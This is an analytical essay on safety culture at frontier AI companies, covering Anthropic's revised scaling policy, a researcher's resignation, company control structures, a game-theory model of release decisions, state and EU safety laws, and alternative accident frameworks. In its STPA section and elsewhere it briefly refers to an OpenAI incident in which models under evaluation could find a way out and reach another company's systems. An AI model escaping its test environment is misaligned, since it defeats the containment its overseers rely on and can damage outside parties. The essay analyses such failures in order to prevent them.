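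Anthropic has also redefined its threshold for automated AI research twice since the rewrite. An outside review is compulsory only if the Trust requests one or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed this threshold. In version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly helps to double the overall rate of progress. A large contribution doesn't count under the second test if other factors slow progress by as much. Anthropic argues that a steady trend is less alarming than an accelerating one, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

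The new documents are still in effect after their first months. By April the company had met two of its roadmap goals, although one was only to launch some ambitious security research projects. It replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

### Growth, a stock market listing and a resignation

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of their early colleagues came from the AI safety community. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day worth about $1.76 trillion, though its value later fell towards $1 trillion. For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. They said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

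The rewrite came nine months before the listing, so pressure from public shareholders can't have caused it, though plans for a listing might have played a part. The influence of growth is easier to document, because Anthropic cited its growth as one reason when it restricted access to complete Risk Reports in July.

The dispute inside Anthropic became public on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned in a series of posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the safety work inadequate for the competitive pressure around it, not fake. He also argued that researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a rival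 to go faster, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss his protest as self-interested.

Some colleagues openly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The *New York Times* saw similar support in an internal chat. One employee said that Coxon had merely made public what staff had been saying all along, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits,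 sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026).

These reactions suggest that at least some people at Anthropic feel free to speak. If employees were afraid to, a senior one would be unlikely to announce that the company has no plan for its central problem. But if staff had been raising the issue internally for a long time, the chat message is also a complaint that raising it had changed too little. In Reason's terms, Anthropic may have a healthy reporting culture but a weaker learning culture. The speak-up channel could not have helped much, because it handles violations of the policy, and Coxon objected to conduct that the policy allows.

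A few messages can't show what 5,000 people think. It would be more informative to check in a year whether the employees who publicly agreed with Coxon still have their jobs and influence.

### The company's case

Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. The first is that its tests could not establish whether models had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But even a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. The second is that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. The third is that a single company could not meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers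 was "currently not possible".

Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, adds a fourth reason. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted its risk assessors to be able to report bad news without shutting down the business.

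The reasoning behind the policy is what Anthropic calls a *race to the top*, the idea that if one company shows it can be careful and still succeed, customers, employees and governments will expect the same of others, and companies will compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the aim as "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". By this argument, commercial success is part of the safety strategy, because few companies will imitate one that fails.

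There is some evidence that Anthropic's safety policy influenced other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its first version, and eleven companies had done so by early 2026. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require some form of published framework. But companies mostly copied the practice of publishing a policy. Karnofsky has become less hopeful that they will compete over the wording of their promises. He now expects committed employees at some companies to do good work, and other companies to feel pressure to match whatever is visible. If he is right, we should expect rivals to start publishing risk reports as thorough as Anthropic's.

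### The critics' case

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the rewrite but later saw it as positive on balance. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, and keeping it would have sent a costly signal that the danger was real. A report that concludes the risks are too high but justifies going ahead will attract far less attention.

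They also worry that companies which copied Anthropic's promises may copy their removal without adding the new reports. The new measures rely heavily on Anthropic judging its own work, since it sets its goals, grades its progress and decides what to redact.

Their most persuasive criticism is that if no developer can safely slow down alone, as Anthropic argues, the company should campaign harder for laws that slow everyone down. A reader replying to Karnofsky's post made a similar point more sharply, complaining that he treated the lack of regulation as something that simply happens to the company.

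Anthropic has since moved in this direction. Amodei's September essay, published days after Coxon resigned, called for slowing the improvement of AI models. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), a November sequel proposed principles for legislation, including outside evaluators with employee-like access and a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors.

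Some critics distrust Anthropic itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He doubts the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". This secondhand account is not evidence about Anthropic's safeguards, but it shows how much goodwill the company has lost among its former allies.

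### What each frame explains

Neither Anthropic nor its critics use Bolman and Deal's model, so the following readings are interpretation.

The structural frame helps explain what survived. Karnofsky describes how engineers, customer staff and outside partners had to cooperate to protect models against *jailbreaks* (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), although most of them had other priorities. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in many of these decisions and met regularly with the departments. A company of 5,000 needs such a coordinator more than a small group of like-minded researchers does, so growth may have strengthened this part of the policy.

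The pressure on risk assessors looks predictable through the political frame. They worked at the company, and a finding that triggered a pause would have hurt almost everyone there. Version 3.0 relieved the pressure by making the consequences of such a finding less serious for the company. It could have protected the assessors instead, for example by giving the Trust the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold.

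The human resource frame draws attention to people like Coxon and Hubinger, who seem to have agreed about the danger but made opposite choices. Someone who joined Anthropic to reduce the risks of AI needs to believe that the work does so. Coxon's abandoned options suggest that higher pay can't replace that belief. The company may keep such people only as long as they find the race to the top convincing.

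The symbolic frame explains why a promise that few experts expected Anthropic to keep mattered so much. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would ever pause. Karnofsky complains that people treated the policy as a "sacred cow" and as a way of "binding ourselves to the mast", and concedes that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. For many supporters, the promise set Anthropic apart from its rivals. Bolman and Deal would expect its loss to need some public mourning. Karnofsky wrote instead that he was "affirmatively excited", which was honest but probably did little to console anyone. Critics might add that mourning would not be enough, because they wanted Anthropic to restore the promise.

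### Too costly or badly designed?

Two simpler explanations could account for the revised commitments without the frames. Competition may have made the old commitments too hard to keep, or experience may have shown that they were badly designed. Anthropic's policy emphasises competition, attributing the new approach to "a collective action problem", while Karnofsky writes that the revision is foremost about "learning from design flaws".

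The explanations overlap more than this suggests. One flaw Karnofsky describes, that the old policy could have made Anthropic stop while others continued, is a flaw only because Anthropic has competitors. Other flaws would have troubled even a monopolist, such as tests that could show neither safety nor danger. The old policy also pushed staff to concentrate on preventing model theft, and Karnofsky fears that this led them to neglect more ordinary security.

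Bad design explains why Anthropic changed the policy, but the burden of following it better explains why Anthropic loosened it. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could treat it as dangerous, as Anthropic did when it activated ASL-3. It could do this because the ASL-3 safeguards were manageable. At the higher levels, the same caution might have meant pausing for years, and Anthropic loosened the rule for those levels instead.

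Better evidence could separate the two:

- **Early drafts.** Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025. If the first drafts clarified the thresholds and kept the pause, and the pause disappeared only as rivals caught up, cost was probably decisive. If the first drafts already abandoned it because the tests were unreliable, design was.
- **Well-designed promises that cost money.** Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staff or spending for the roadmap's safety goals. Such a promise needs no ambiguous threshold and is clearly achievable. If Anthropic keeps declining to make one, bad design becomes a less convincing explanation for its caution about commitments.
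- **A change in the competition.** Suppose a law slowed every developer down. If cost was the main obstacle, Anthropic should then accept a strict rule about when to pause. If design was, it should still object to fixed thresholds.

Amodei's support for a legal speed limit is early evidence for the cost explanation, because it suggests he can accept a firm limit when it also binds his rivals. But a company gives up much less by recommending a law than by obeying one.

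## Where do the frames fail for firms with different incentives?

Amodei wants a speed limit on AI development that would also bind Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic's internal workings alone do not explain why those rivals matter so much. Bolman and Deal wrote mainly for managers who want to change their own organisation, but an AI developer considering whether to delay a release also has to take account of its owners, its competitors and the law.

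Each frame's usual remedies depend on an assumption that may not hold for every developer. Structural remedies work only if one authority can set the rules, and human resource remedies work only if managers can reconcile the interests of staff and company. Political remedies depend on the decisive bargaining happening inside the firm, and symbolic remedies depend on shared values being more than marketing. This is an interpretation, since Bolman and Deal do not state these assumptions so directly.

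### Who controls six developers

The last two columns of this table are judgements about incentives, not statements by the companies.

| Developer | Who controls it | What a delay could cost | What a delay could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation, which appoints the directors | Revenue and momentum before a planned share sale | A lower risk of another public failure |
| Anthropic | Its founders and a trust | Revenue it needs to pay for computing | Its reputation for safety |
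| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, where Google's two founders hold a majority of votes | Ground lost to chatbots that compete with its search engine | Protection for a profitable existing business |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | Its chance to catch up with the leaders | Protection for a profitable existing business |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through his rocket company SpaceX | Its chance to catch up with the leaders | Little, as it has no reputation for caution to protect |
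| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Attention and users | A last chance to fix a model before publishing it for anyone to copy |

In October 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft held 27 per cent (Fortune, 2025), the nonprofit about 26 per cent (Neowin, *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*), and employees and other investors around 47 per cent (Transformer, *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*). The deal also removed a cap on investors' returns, under which any profit above 100 times an investor's original stake would have gone to the nonprofit. Investors now have more to gain if OpenAI outcompetes its rivals.

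The nonprofit has money at stake too. Its OpenAI shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The nonprofit is supposed to insist on a delay when one is needed, but it would lose money if the delay lowered OpenAI's value.

On paper, OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty than Anthropic's. On questions of safety and security, they may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. But OpenAI's stricter duty did not prevent the Hugging Face breach. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never explained which decisions it counts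 as safety and security decisions. The decision to restart the tests on 7 July may never have reached a director.

Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's share structure with the ones that let Zuckerberg and Musk control their companies. Founders with that much power can ignore shareholders who complain about a delay or a rushed release.

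### Structural frame: can one authority set the rules?

DeepSeek can decide which safeguards to build into a model. But it publishes its models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy and retrain it to ignore the safeguards. Once it publishes the weights, DeepSeek can't recall the model or monitor how people use it. A rule like OpenAI's 30-minute pause would help only before publication.

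Anthropic has the opposite problem, since several bodies have some authority over a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks how management, the board and the Trust would resolve a disagreement, and who would ensure that the company got the required approvals first. Ordinary shareholders have little power to make the company answer these questions. Outside investors can enforce the Trust's terms in court only if they hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At the share price on Anthropic's first day of trading, such a stake would probably have cost more than $100 billion.

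There is also evidence that Anthropic can impose an expensive delay on itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of a new model to improve its protection against theft. This is a good counterexample, but the safeguards protected some of the company's most valuable property, so safety and profit both favored the delay. A delay that protected only the public would be harder for the company to accept.

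### Human resource frame: can staff and company want the same thing?

Training, support and a say in decisions can improve the fit between people and their employer, but some researchers want something their employers can't easily give them. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. According to a summary of her report, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), some of these sources believe that people can stay in control even if AI becomes much more capable, while others think companies should stop training new models for now.

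No training course will satisfy someone in the second group. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A researcher who wants a pause is asking the company to give up that plan.

A good fit between staff and company can also be dangerous. Employees who own shares gain from a successful launch, so they and their managers may happily agree on a release whose risks fall on everyone else. The human resource frame leaves out people who neither work for the company nor buy from it.

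Staff and company conflict less over a slowdown that would apply to the whole industry. Amodei has called for much the same thing as the employees who signed July's petition for slower development. OpenAI's representatives told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Researchers and executives are more likely to disagree about what their own company should do if the others carry on.

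### Political frame: does the decisive bargaining happen inside the firm?

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to permit all lawful uses of its models by the US government, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a risk to national security. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the court case that followed. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. The consequences of Anthropic's decision depended on a president and several judges, whatever arguments went on inside the company about military uses.

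Competitors also limit what a company's internal debates can settle, because a safety team that persuades Anthropic to slow down cannot make OpenAI do the same. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but will adopt the rest of Amodei's proposals for slowing down only if the whole industry does.

Internal bargaining can still decide a particular release, as it did when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee twice formally asked for a delay. Those delays would be more impressive if a rival had been about to launch a similar model, but OpenAI has not published the dates.

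### Symbolic frame: are shared values more than marketing?

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both warned that their best models were dangerous and needed regulation, while their companies were preparing to sell shares. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried, that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. Warning that a product could endanger humanity can also advertise it, because the warning implies that the product is very powerful.

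Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused some training. Both replies are fair, and a warning can be both sincere and good for business.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei compared AI's progress to a car that could suddenly go 200 miles per hour, and said, "Maybe let's only drive at 90" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is holding back, because they don't know how fast it could develop AI.

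The dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence that Anthropic's values are more than marketing. The company lost government customers and warned investors that it would suffer "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide. Its stated value passed the test that separated Medtronic from Siemens, because upholding it required a sacrifice. The refusal may have pleased employees and some customers, which would make the sacrifice smaller. It also concerned how a customer could use existing models, so it does not show that Anthropic would hold back a profitable new one.

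### A game between two firms

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, shows why competition makes it hard for a company to be careful. In a simple example, two firms, A and B, must each decide whether to ship a new model now or hold it back for more testing. The invented numbers below represent how well each firm does commercially, with A's result first.

| | B holds back | B ships |
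|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A ships** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by shipping and 3 by waiting. If B ships, A gets 2 by shipping and 1 by waiting. A does better by shipping either way, and so does B. So both ship and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose A improves its safety culture, perhaps with the help of all four frames, so that its leaders place an extra value *v* on holding back for its own sake. Holding back is now worth 3 + *v* to them if B waits and 1 + *v* if B ships, while shipping is still worth 4 if B waits and 2 if B ships. A therefore holds back whatever B does if *v* is greater than 1.

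B's payoff for each outcome has not changed, so B still ships. Because A's better culture has changed A's behaviour, A's commercial payoff drops from 2 to 1, and B's commercial payoff from shipping doubles from 2 to 4.

A penalty works differently. If every firm that ships early loses an amount *p*, shipping is worth 4 − *p* when the rival waits and 2 − *p* when the rival ships. Waiting is still worth 3 when the rival waits and 1 when the rival ships. If *p* is greater than 1, both firms wait and get 3 each, and neither incurs the penalty.

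The next table shows these results, using 1.5 for both the cultural value and the penalty, along with two variations.

| Change to the game | A | B | Commercial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ships | Ships | 2, 2 |
| A's culture values holding back by 1.5 | Holds back | Ships | 1, 4 |
| Both cultures value it by 1.5 | Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 |
| A penalty of 1.5 for shipping | Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 |
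| The same penalty, but shipping alone is worth 6 to A | Ships | Holds back | 4.5, 1 |

Anthropic hopes its race to the top will achieve what the third row describes. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, doubts that this will happen while the company treats its competitors as adversaries. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), he argued in a letter to former colleagues that a company can't easily set an example for people it has alienated.

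The last row shows why differences between companies matter. A firm with an unusually strong reason to be first, such as a share sale that depends on it, may accept a penalty that would deter every other firm. The penalty would have to exceed 3 to deter this firm.

Real companies also compete more than once, which can help them cooperate. Suppose each firm waits until the other ships, then ships in every later round. A firm that ships first gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in every later one. If each round matters to the firm only a fraction *d* as much as the one before, its later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than the immediate gain of 1 if *d* is more than one half. Patient firms could therefore keep a truce without a law or a special culture.

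But each firm would have to notice when the other cheated, and AI companies keep their newest models secret. A company that expects the next model to decide the race also has little reason to care about later rounds.

The game leaves out the public. If shipping early endangers other people, even the best result for both firms may not be safe enough.

### Researchers who can go elsewhere

If a company's best researchers leave whenever it behaves recklessly, their departure penalizes it as a fine would. Although they are employees, much of their power comes from outside the company, because its competitors want to hire them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation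 if they want to keep such people.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers and other employees say they also helped move the company away from resisting regulation and towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits.

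It is hard to know how much of this the researchers achieved. OpenAI attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology, and Curi's sources say executives have also adapted to a public backlash against AI. All these successes concern politics, and Curi gives no example of researchers stopping a release. OpenAI and Anthropic went on developing more powerful models throughout the debate. The October dismissals showed that OpenAI will fire safety researchers if it thinks they have broken its rules.

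Researchers would penalize recklessness in the game only if they left whichever company was most reckless. If they go to the company that pays most, they may reward the firm that ships first. Their power may also fade, because a company that needs fewer researchers loses less when one resigns. Nolan reports that Anthropic tells investors its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research".

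### What investors can and can't do

Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has promised roughly $800 billion to the companies that supply its computing, compared with $131 billion on hand. Anthropic therefore needs its revenue to keep growing even if no shareholder complains about a delay. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of the company's legal duty to benefit humanity.

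Investors also have reason to want caution. Anthropic warns them that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI, so a serious accident could make their shares worthless. But shareholders can't lose more than they paid, while the harm to other people has no such limit. Investors who care only about their own money will therefore accept more risk than the public would.

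Sharma suggests that before a board approves a launch, it should ask the chief financial officer how a 90-day delay would affect the company's cash, its obligations to customers and its executives' pay. If a delay would cause a financial crisis, the power to pause exists only on paper. The answer would also help the board estimate the stakes in its own version of the game.

Shareholders can ask for such a test, but they can't insist on it at a company whose founders hold most of the votes. OpenAI may soon face the same questions. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reports that it filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026 without deciding on a date. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the Safety and Security Committee's powers would survive a listing.

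### What the laws require

Regulators can set rules for several competitors at once, which no company can do through its own culture. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, describes the main rules as of January.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model, with stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a frontier safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. They must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This rule covers dangers like OpenAI's breach, which release policies can miss.

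New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires more detailed frameworks. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

SB 53 also fills a gap in speak-up channels like Anthropic's, which covers only violations of the company's own policy. Large developers in California must give staff who work on risk an anonymous way to report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a rule. The company must then send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. An engineer on a risk team could therefore report a permitted release that they thought was dangerous.

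SB 53 protects these employees from retaliation when they report such a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate it. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October say they lost their jobs over their contact with outside safety organisations. The law might not protect someone in that position, even if the information they shared was important and true.

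The European Union's code of practice comes closest to regulating safety culture directly. Companies that sign it promise to let staff openly challenge decisions about risk, maintain channels for raising concerns, and give risk teams enough resources. They also promise to keep those teams independent and to give them incentives to estimate risks correctly. This last promise addresses the pressure on risk assessors that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against people who inform the authorities, and to remind workers of their whistleblower policy each year.

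The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, but Meta declined. Meta must still obey the underlying law, the AI Act, and show its compliance in some other way.

It is doubtful whether any of these laws provides a penalty greater than 1. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.8 billion. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or about 11 days' worth. A fine that large is a much stronger deterrent, but a company might accept it to beat a rival by several months. Several violations, lawsuits and bad publicity could add to a company's losses from breaking either law.

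A bigger difficulty is that California punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks, not for shipping too early, so a developer that promises little has few commitments to break. The laws also don't reach every competitor equally. California's whistleblower protections, for example, are of little use to staff at DeepSeek, which is based in China.

### Can the political frame include outsiders?

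A defender of the model could argue that the problem is only that people have used the political frame too narrowly. The frame's five propositions don't require the interest groups to work for the same company. Bolman and Deal's reading of the *Challenger* disaster included NASA's promises to Congress and the threat to Thiokol's monopoly. *Reframing Organizations* also describes companies as political agents in a larger system of competitors, customers and governments.

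The defence is good. An analyst who drew a wider political map of Anthropic would include OpenAI, the Pentagon, shareholders, state lawmakers and sought-after researchers. The map would help explain why Amodei campaigns for a law, and why employees of rival companies signed the same petition. It would also show possible allies that a manager would miss by looking only at the organisation chart.

But the map does not show how much pressure is enough. In the game, a penalty of 1.1 changes the outcome and a penalty of 0.9 does not, but the political frame describes both as a regulator with some power over two competitors. Telling them apart requires estimating what each company gains by shipping first, how likely it is to be caught, and what it would then lose.

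The frame's remedies are also less effective outside the company. Bolman and Deal recommend arenas where opponents can bargain with rules and a referee. Inside a firm, the chief executive or the board can be the referee, as Mulally was at Ford. Competing AI companies have no common boss, and competition law limits what they can agree to about holding back products. Only governments can referee between them, and in a race that includes China, more than one government would have to agree.

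The political frame also gives no reason to consider people without power. It predicts, often correctly, that groups with money, votes or rare skills will shape the outcome. Most people a dangerous model could harm have none of these, so a bargain that satisfied every influential group could still leave them at risk.

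## Would another framework work better, and how could one test it?

Bolman and Deal's model has three well-developed alternatives: the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's method, research on high-reliability organisations, and the sociologist Andrew Hopkins's argument that structure creates culture. They explain accidents differently, so an investigator who switches from one to another will collect different evidence and recommend different remedies. An analyst using Bolman and Deal's political frame, for example, can overlook people who have no power to bargain. Leveson reduces that risk by starting with a list of losses that anyone could suffer.

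### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson regards an accident as a failure of control. The controller can be a person, a team, software or a regulator. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four things a controller needs: a goal, a way to act on the process it controls, a way to observe that process, and an accurate model of how the process works. Accidents often happen when the controller's model is wrong, even if every part of the system works as designed.

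Leveson's method for finding hazards in advance, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. The examples below, from OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, are an interpretation.

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** One loss is damage to another company's computers. A hazard is a state that could lead to a loss, such as a model under test being able to reach the internet without permission.
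2. **Map the controls.** The analyst draws who can act on what, and what information comes back. On-call staff can stop an evaluation, and alerts tell them what it is doing.
3. **Look for unsafe actions.** A controller can fail to act, take the wrong action, act at the wrong time, or apply an action for too long or too short a time. On 27 June, staff did not stop the evaluation. On 7 July, evaluations resumed while the models could still find a way out.
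4. **Explain how each could happen.** Perhaps an alert never arrived, or the staff misunderstood what they were controlling.

The fourth step leads directly to the misunderstanding that the four frames missed. Closing the known gaps would have been enough if nothing had been looking for new ones. An analyst who asked what the responders had to believe for their remedy to work might have noticed that assumption. But an analyst who shared the responders' belief could have drawn the wrong diagram and missed it too.

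In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three AI products: a system that warns Dutch doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an insulin pump in Canada that adjusts its own doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Most of the method carried over, but they had to allow for AI that people control in one setting and that in effect controls people in another, as when a hospital requires doctors to use the AI's warnings. They also found a type of failure that traditional analyses rarely consider, in which a model's abilities change faster than the safeguards around it.

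Some of the hazards were organisational. Model developers often had no way to send feedback to the people who had collected their data, and a deadline could leave them too little time to meet safety requirements. Finding such problems takes a lot of access. For the insulin pump alone, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. She checked the hazards against published research and expert opinion rather than later accidents, so the study shows that STPA identifies plausible hazards but doesn't establish whether it predicts the ones that occur in practice.

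Google uses STPA on its own infrastructure. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) describes a significant outage in 2021 involving a program that cut the computing quota of any internal service that seemed to need less. The program received wrong information about a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but the system sent no warning of the pending cut, which took effect and caused the outage. Engineers had studied how the program adjusted quotas much more closely than they had studied the information it relied on.

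According to the article, published by the computing association USENIX, each analysis takes weeks of an engineer's time, and together the analyses have revealed hundreds of ways for things to go wrong. Falzone and Sloss, who work at Google and promote the method, don't report whether it has made outages rarer.

An STPA diagram can include the board and the regulator as well as the software. It can show that an employee is able to press a stop button, but not whether she is afraid to.

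### Strong responses to weak signals

Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations that run hazardous technology with very few accidents. Dietterich's *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) presented their findings to AI researchers. People in these organisations are preoccupied with failure. They assume that the system can fail in ways nobody has seen, and they treat a long period without problems as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends that AI developers adopt the same attitude, including by closely studying every anomaly and near miss.

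On this view, disasters grow out of small signs that people explained away. Most organisations respond weakly to such signs, while a high-reliability organisation responds strongly. An investigator therefore needs records of near misses and odd results, and has to find out what staff did about them. OpenAI's alert of 27 June is a good example, because responders identified the source and let the evaluation continue.

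Research on high-reliability organisations has a design weakness. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes an early definition of them as organisations that operate hazardous systems "at high capacity with very low risk". If researchers choose organisations for their good records, they can describe what those organisations have in common but can't tell how many others with the same habits had accidents.

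*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) objects that this research confuses reliability with safety. Google's quota program shows the difference. It reliably did what its designers intended, and so cut the quota of a service that needed more.

Noticing weak signals is also useless if nobody acts on them. Hopkins (2018), in *The use and abuse of culture*, describes a programme at BP's Texas City refinery that taught workers to spot early signs of danger. They became good at it and reported what they saw, but BP had set aside no resources to deal with the reports. The workers soon lost faith in the programme, and a few months after it began, the refinery had a major accident.

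### Structure before values

Hopkins's own explanation starts with how an organisation monitors and rewards people. Australian railways, for example, had a strong culture of punctuality. Managers received figures on late trains twice a day. A driver who lost time faced intimidating questions and, in extreme cases, a fine or suspension. Investigators of a crash at Glenbrook in New South Wales found that this culture had contributed, because the driver was speeding to make up time. The railways had created the culture by employing many people to enforce punctuality, not by asking drivers to value it. They did this partly because politicians and the public demanded it.

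The investigator therefore needs information about bonus rules, budgets and reporting lines. At Texas City, the manager responsible for preventing explosions and leaks had no reporting line to BP's corporate head of safety, according to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, by Monteiro, Hopkins and Melo, describes three situations at an oil and gas company in which a decentralised structure contributed to bad outcomes.

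Hopkins opposes Boeing's recent attempt to change its culture through a new set of five values. In *What's wrong with Boeing's approach to culture change* (Hopkins, 2025), he proposes a reporting system instead. Employees could report any concern without deciding whether it counted as an incident. Each written report would go automatically to the employee's supervisor, a more senior manager and a central safety office whose head reports to the chief executive. The supervisor would have to reply, and everyone who received the report would see the answer.

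He also rejects Reason's idea of a just culture for this purpose. He argues that people will be too frightened to report if the company reserves the right to punish some of the conduct that reports reveal. He wants a guarantee that no one who makes a report or is named in one will suffer for it. The guarantee would encourage reports, but it could also protect someone who had knowingly put others in danger.

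Hopkins thinks a culture starts to change as soon as top managers change their behaviour and back it with consequences. His example is a Korean shipyard where Shell was building a large vessel. Shell's contract required the yard to sack the senior manager of any area where somebody died. After the first death, the manager lost his job, and Hopkins says behaviour changed immediately. He gives no accident figures. The threat could also have encouraged managers to hide less serious accidents, and it fits badly with his later advice on punishment.

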